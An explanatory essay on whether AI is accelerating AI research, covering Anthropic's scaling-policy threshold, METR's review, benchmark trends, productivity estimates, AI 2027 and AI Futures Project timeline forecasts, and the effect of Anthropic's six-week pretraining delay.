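Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at the point where roughly two years of AI progress happen in one year. Rodriguez explains that the company plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development.

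*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

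In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast as it would be without AI.

METR reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had been more critical of the February risk report. Its May review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

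Anthropic and METR could both be right about the speed of research, because they make different comparisons. METR estimates that research is now about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is less than double. But the threshold is relative to the pace of progress in an earlier period. For that comparison, METR's estimate is 1.9, and 2 is well inside the margin of error.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The wording supports this reading, since it requires only that Anthropic "expect" a doubling and that the link to AI be plausible. The main doubt is about the reference rate. If Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025 was unusually slow, doubling that rate may not double the fastest rate it had sustained.

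In its IPO filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On the day METR's assessment appeared, McCandlish wrote that the company planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy.

### What public benchmarks show

Public data show an earlier acceleration across the industry. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began to grow 40 percent faster that October.

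*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether such changes were more than noise. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. A flexible curve can fit past data well just by following random fluctuations, but it then tends to predict poorly.

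Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's main index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics tests. Across the three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the researchers couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

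The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on that kind of work, which may explain the result. However, Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

All three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can easily reward a model for correct answers in these subjects, so progress there may have sped up more than progress in general. Anthropic's index has the same weakness, and METR lists it as one reason its estimate could be too high.

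Epoch's result also shows that AI progress can speed up without AI doing much of the research. Epoch links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and to the increases in reinforcement learning and computing power per answer that came at about the same time. A new technique could also have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

Time horizons seem to show an even larger change. Their doubling time since 2024 is less than half their doubling time since 2019. Because the longer period includes the shorter one, the difference between the years before and after the start of 2024 must be even larger.

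These figures are sensitive to the choice of tasks, however. When METR enlarged its task collection in early 2026, its estimate of the horizon for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. This made GPT-5's horizon 59 times as long as GPT-4's, up from 16 times. METR considers the new collection better but thinks the added tasks may differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

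The newest models are the hardest to measure because they can do most of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those and relies on estimates for the other 26. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying the team was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements, referring to an even wider range for Claude Opus 4.6.

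### Why personal productivity is not the pace of progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, they estimated that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier was about half that. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

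A twelvefold gain on some tasks can be a much smaller gain overall. Suppose a researcher spends 60 percent of the week on work that AI makes twelve times as fast, and 40 percent on meetings and decisions that it doesn't speed up. What used to take a week then takes 0.4 + 0.6/12 = 0.45 weeks, so the researcher is only about 2.2 times as productive.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter definition, under which a fourfold gain means the company would be just as happy with no AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of any kind of work in each hour. The essay responds to an earlier claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, and considers a gain that large very unlikely.

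Even if researchers did everything faster, the pace of progress would rise by much less. Cotra explains this by calculating how much faster researchers must work to double the pace. AI progress comes from both computing power and software. If each used to contribute half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

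Software research requires both thinking and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much thinking. Cotra estimates that the amount of thinking must have risen four- to ninefold at the start, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she estimates that around a tenfold increase is needed by now.

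The same reasoning can convert a gain in researchers' speed into an overall pace of progress. The table assumes that software previously accounted for half of all progress, and it does not adjust for ideas becoming harder to find. The last column uses the estimate that staff pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

| Researchers work | Overall pace if thinking is half of research | Overall pace if thinking is a third of research |
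|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 times as fast | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 times as fast | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 12 times as fast | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The twelvefold reports are therefore compatible with METR's estimate that the pace has doubled. Cotra says they match her tenfold figure surprisingly well, but this is only weak confirmation. If thinking were a third of research, tripling the pace of software progress would take 27 times as much thinking, instead of nine times as much.

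Counting code avoids some of the problems with asking people. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024. The amount was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

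METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) asks what eight times as much code implies about research as a whole. If the code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding tools alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

If every research project needs a fixed amount of code, eight times the code means eight times as many projects. If researchers can partly replace other work with extra code, the gain is smaller. For example, if coding is half of research and the elasticity of substitution is 1, output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

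Most of the doubt is about the code. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold rise is really fourfold, and the gain in the second example falls to a factor of 2. If it uses four times as many, the gain is only a factor of 1.4. According to the table, even a twofold gain for researchers would raise the overall pace by no more than about 20 percent.

Controlled trials provide better evidence, but the best-known one is now out of date. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. According to IBM's Japanese article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, the programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

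Most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial is weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. It is still a reason for caution about self-reports, because the programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4. If self-reports at Anthropic were off by the same factor, a reported twelvefold gain would really be roughly eightfold. However, a rough guess about a whole job could easily be further off than an estimate of time spent on particular tasks.

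In a May 2026 survey of technical workers, METR asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced. The two can differ because people can use AI to do work they would not otherwise have bothered with. Someone who produces five analyses in the time one used to take, but needs only two of them, works five times as fast without producing five times the value. METR considers such surveys flawed but cheap, and says their most serious problem is that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

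Success rates on research tasks can also be a misleading measure of research speed. If a company's AI agents used to finish a quarter of the tasks that staff gave them and now finish half, the company's research hasn't necessarily doubled in speed. Staff may hand over only the tasks that suit the agents, and somebody still has to find and fix the failures. The kinds of work the agents do badly can also hold up the rest.

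### Has the slope really changed?

A year of rapid progress could be the start of a lasting speedup or a one-time jump. Anthropic's index used to rise by about 15 points a year and has recently risen by about 29. A single improvement worth 14 points, on top of the old trend, would give the same total. Either way, the company made about two years of progress in one, but the next year would bring about 29 points if the trend has changed and about 15 if it has not.

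Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support the second reading, a single jump at Claude Mythos with little change otherwise. The main evidence against it is that the unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly after the jump. This makes a change in slope more likely, but Anthropic finished training all three within about four months, which is a short time to establish a trend.

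Cotra argues that if AI had raised research effort once and then stopped improving, progress would already have begun to slow as problems got harder. A pace that stays doubled therefore suggests that AI's contribution is still growing, as do the staff polls and Anthropic's automation index.

However, some causes of fast growth can't last. *METR Time Horizons* mentions Toby Ord's view that AI models have improved recently mainly because companies let them use more computing power for each task. If so, progress could soon return to its pre-2024 pace. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because it covers only the computing power used to make a model.

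What the index measures may also have changed. Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on a growing number of its benchmarks, so fewer benchmarks are useful for comparing the newest models. When METR revised its time horizons, the measured pace since 2023 rose by a factor of 1.26. If Anthropic's index overstated the pace by the same factor, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would really be 1.5. METR notes that the error could go the other way, since the index has sometimes understated growth in what models achieve in practice.

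Unlike a benchmark score, revenue has no maximum, but one company's revenue can grow faster without any acceleration in AI as a whole. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 81-fold. Some of that growth may have come from taking customers from OpenAI. METR's lower figure for all developers suggests that one company's benchmark scores could be misleading in the same way.

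Whether the faster pace lasts also depends on the inputs to research. METR saw no evidence that a lack of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it is not confident in that conclusion, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

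## How do forecasters turn a speed-up into dates?

To turn a speed-up into a date, forecasters also need to know how much progress remains before the event they are predicting. If an AI system would take ten years to build at the old pace, and research now moves twice as fast, it will take five years, or less if the pace keeps rising. The hardest parts are estimating the ten years and predicting how the pace will change.

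The best-known calculation of this kind comes from AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI far surpasses people at every kind of thinking by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long human researchers would take to complete each step towards superintelligence without AI, then divide that time by the speed-up they expect from AI during that step.

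This thought experiment keeps the number of human researchers and their supply of chips fixed, so the estimates already allow for ideas getting harder to find. The speed-up compares software progress with AI to progress without it, not to a past rate.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Time to the next milestone, people only | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineer, faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 |
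| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best AI researcher, faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best person | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The first date is an assumption, and the others follow from it. Together, the three steps cover 118 years of human work in about 13 months.

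### One step in numbers

The first step begins with a speed-up of 5 and ends with one of 25. Four years of work would take 9.6 months at a constant 5 and 1.9 months at a constant 25. The step takes longer than the 3.2 months that the midpoint, 15, would give, because more of its calendar time passes at low speed-ups than at high ones.

Suppose the speed-up rises by the same percentage with each equal share of the work. The first two years of work then take 3.3 months and the last two take 1.5, for a total of 4.8 months. If m is the factor by which the speed-up rises during a step, the general formula is:

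calendar time = (human-only time / starting speed-up) × (1 − 1/m) / ln m

Here m is 5, so the step takes 4/5 × 0.8/1.609, or 0.40 years. The correct average speed-up is about 10, and using the midpoint, 15, makes the step look a third shorter than it is. The error grows with m. In the last step, where the speed-up rises eightfold, the midpoint gives one month instead of 1.9.

The formula reproduces Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians for the second and third steps, 0.3 and 0.16 years. For the first step it gives 0.4 years, but their median is 0.3 because they see a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher.

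### Where the inputs come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. To estimate the overall speed-up, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply several guesses. For example, giving all the chips to one team at a time might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and running smaller experiments by a factor of 1.2 to 2. The product of all the guesses is 5.8, which they lower to 5.

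For the superhuman researcher, the same method gave a speed-up of 417. The forecasters thought this was far too high, so they relied instead on surveys of AI researchers, which gave 24 and 26. That was sensible, but their figure of 5 for the previous milestone still depends on the method they distrusted for this one.

The 19 years come from a calculation about total research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that building an AI as good as a company's median researcher takes ten years' worth of human work, and guess that matching the best researcher takes another five. Total effort therefore rises 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. They define the next gap as twice as large, so effort must rise 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years of work. If they had guessed ten years instead of five, the result would have been 60 years.

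The forecasters say they are very uncertain. Their 80 percent interval for this step runs from 2.3 to 380 years of human work, and for the last step from 2.4 to one million years. The resulting interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the objection about slow steps to these speed-ups. In the discussion of the essay, the forecasters reply that a superhuman AI researcher must, by definition, be able to do everything that staff at AI companies now do to improve AI. No human bottleneck therefore remains by the time the speed-up reaches 25, though experiments still need chips. But this definition also makes the milestone harder to reach, so reaching it may take more than four years of human work.

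### Did the curve decide the date?

The March 2027 starting date drew on a separate model, described in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). One version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. It gave substantial weight to a faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. The pseudonymous writer titotal argued in 2025 that this assumption largely determined the date, regardless of the data.

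As a simplified example, suppose the time horizon must reach one month of work, or 167 hours, and the next doubling will take five months. The table compares a steady exponential with a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Time horizon today | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 66 months | 38 months |
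| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

On the second curve, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. An AI with a one-second horizon reaches the target only 16 months after an AI with a one-hour horizon, even though its horizon is 3,600 times shorter. With steady doubling, the gap would be almost five years. A forecaster using the second curve could therefore badly mismeasure today's models and still get nearly the same date.

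The forecasters' defence of the curve's shape is theoretical. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced their next model, argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. The time horizon will then be infinite, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. This is a good argument that the curve will bend, but it doesn't establish when, which the forecast depends on.

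The choice of curve makes a large difference in their own results. With every other input at its median, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the faster curve and in September 2028 on a plain exponential. titotal was right that the curve moved the date a lot, though even the exponential gave a fairly early date. In the newer model, with Kokotajlo's settings, switching to an exponential delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to be doing recently, the date is 2030 even on an exponential.

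### A continuous model

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, drops the separate steps. It calculates the pace of software progress continuously from the number of researchers, the computing power for experiments and the ability of the AI systems at that moment. Better software produces better AI systems, which raise the pace again.

The original version started with coding, extending METR's time horizons until AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone called the *automated coder*. It also allowed for slower growth in chips and hiring, and for AI speeding up the work.

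The next stage depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less once a company runs short of chips for experiments, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, an AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

After that, AI improves its own taste. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of the speed-up takes less time than the last, much as it does when r is above 1 in the software feedback loop. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before.

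If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take under ten months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, they take six and a half years. Progress is faster in the full model, because computing power keeps growing and coding keeps improving. In 38 percent of its simulations, improvements in research taste alone are enough to make each doubling shorter than the last.

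The new model also moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, with median settings in both cases. Most of this five-year shift came from better modelling:

- About two years came from crediting AI with less of a speed-up before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored rising difficulty, and it had a bug in how it raised the speed-up over time.
- About one year came from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff.
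- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from new estimates of the model's settings, partly because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected on one measure.

The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. Eli Lifland had distrusted the old model and put the superhuman coder in 2030, while the model gave December 2028. In December 2025, his median for the automated coder was 2032, and Kokotajlo's was 2030. Both had added a year or more to the model's output, Lifland mainly to allow for mistakes they hadn't found yet.

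### The forecasts in 2026

About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the forecasts moved mostly because of new data. METR had revised its time horizons, and new models had stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

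Kokotajlo based one of his changes on judgement. After seeing how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was, he lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, AI reaches the lower target about six months sooner.

It isn't clear that any time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In a February note on a simpler model, METR (2026) suggested that time horizons were too poorly defined for this kind of forecast, and that rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range more. In August the AI Futures Project made using such estimates its preferred method.

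Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. He also estimated that the gain, meaning the speed-up factor minus 1, was doubling every five months. At that rate, the gain would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19, which gives a date around May 2028. This modelling was new, but it hardly changed the forecasts.

The largest change of the year came in November, from new data. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. That figure is the historical pace of 1 plus AI's 80 percent share of the 0.9 increase, whereas the multiplier of 1.6 is relative to what today's pace would be without AI. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance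 of such a speed-up by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. In the AI 2027 scenario, it happened five months later.

All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

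| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

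The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. They rely heavily on data from one company, and several use METR's estimate directly. The first row also relies on simulations that Lifland and colleagues had considered very unlikely. When they also required those simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

If the true speed-up at Anthropic is 1.3, the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI has raised the pace to only 1.24 times its old level, and the case for moving the dates is much weaker. Lifland and colleagues also looked for the reason their model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so it's hard to know how far to trust its predictions about what happens next.

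### The case for slower change

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of METR's evidence only confirmed what AI companies had been saying for months, so anyone who changed their forecast a lot in November should have changed it earlier.

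Others doubt the evidence itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the strongest published case for longer timelines, using data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasts such as AI 2027 imply that AI systems will be able to complete tasks next year that take people years. In the companies' data, AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied, so the gap between projected and measured performance was widening.

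Naam thinks benchmarks are misleading because their designers need tasks that a computer can grade. Real research is messier, with unclear goals and results that are hard to check.

His argument most weakens forecasts that convert time horizons directly into dates. It weakens the November forecasts less because they rely more on the measured pace at Anthropic, though that measurement also comes from benchmarks. AI can speed up research without completing long tasks alone, and already does so by assisting people, but to replace researchers it would also have to do the messy parts of their work. Naam's data cover only a few months and exclude Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so they can't show whether Anthropic's systems have the same weakness.

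### From a delay to lost progress

Forecasters can also use the conversion in reverse, to estimate how much a pause would postpone later milestones. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

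The AI Futures Project's model gave a much smaller estimate, with the delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The numbers differ because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. If all research stopped for six weeks, later milestones would move back by about six weeks. But during this delay, researchers can keep using existing models to look for better algorithms, then apply what they find when the run begins. The company mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. Two to three days is 5 to 7 percent of 42 days, roughly what one would expect if working without the new model slowed the company's progress by about 6 percent.

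Amodei expects a larger effect. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports his view that smaller-scale research will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. The size of the effect depends on how much AI progress has to wait for a newly pretrained model. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These moves could slow its research in addition to the training delay.

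A shorter wait can have a larger effect if it applies to every model. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays accumulate because each model starts helping with research 14 days late, which delays its successor, and the successor then has its own 14-day wait.

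*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait before using new models would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is fairly small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit but consider it weaker than other ways of slowing progress, because companies could game the measure and would still be free to improve their models by other means, such as further training after pretraining.
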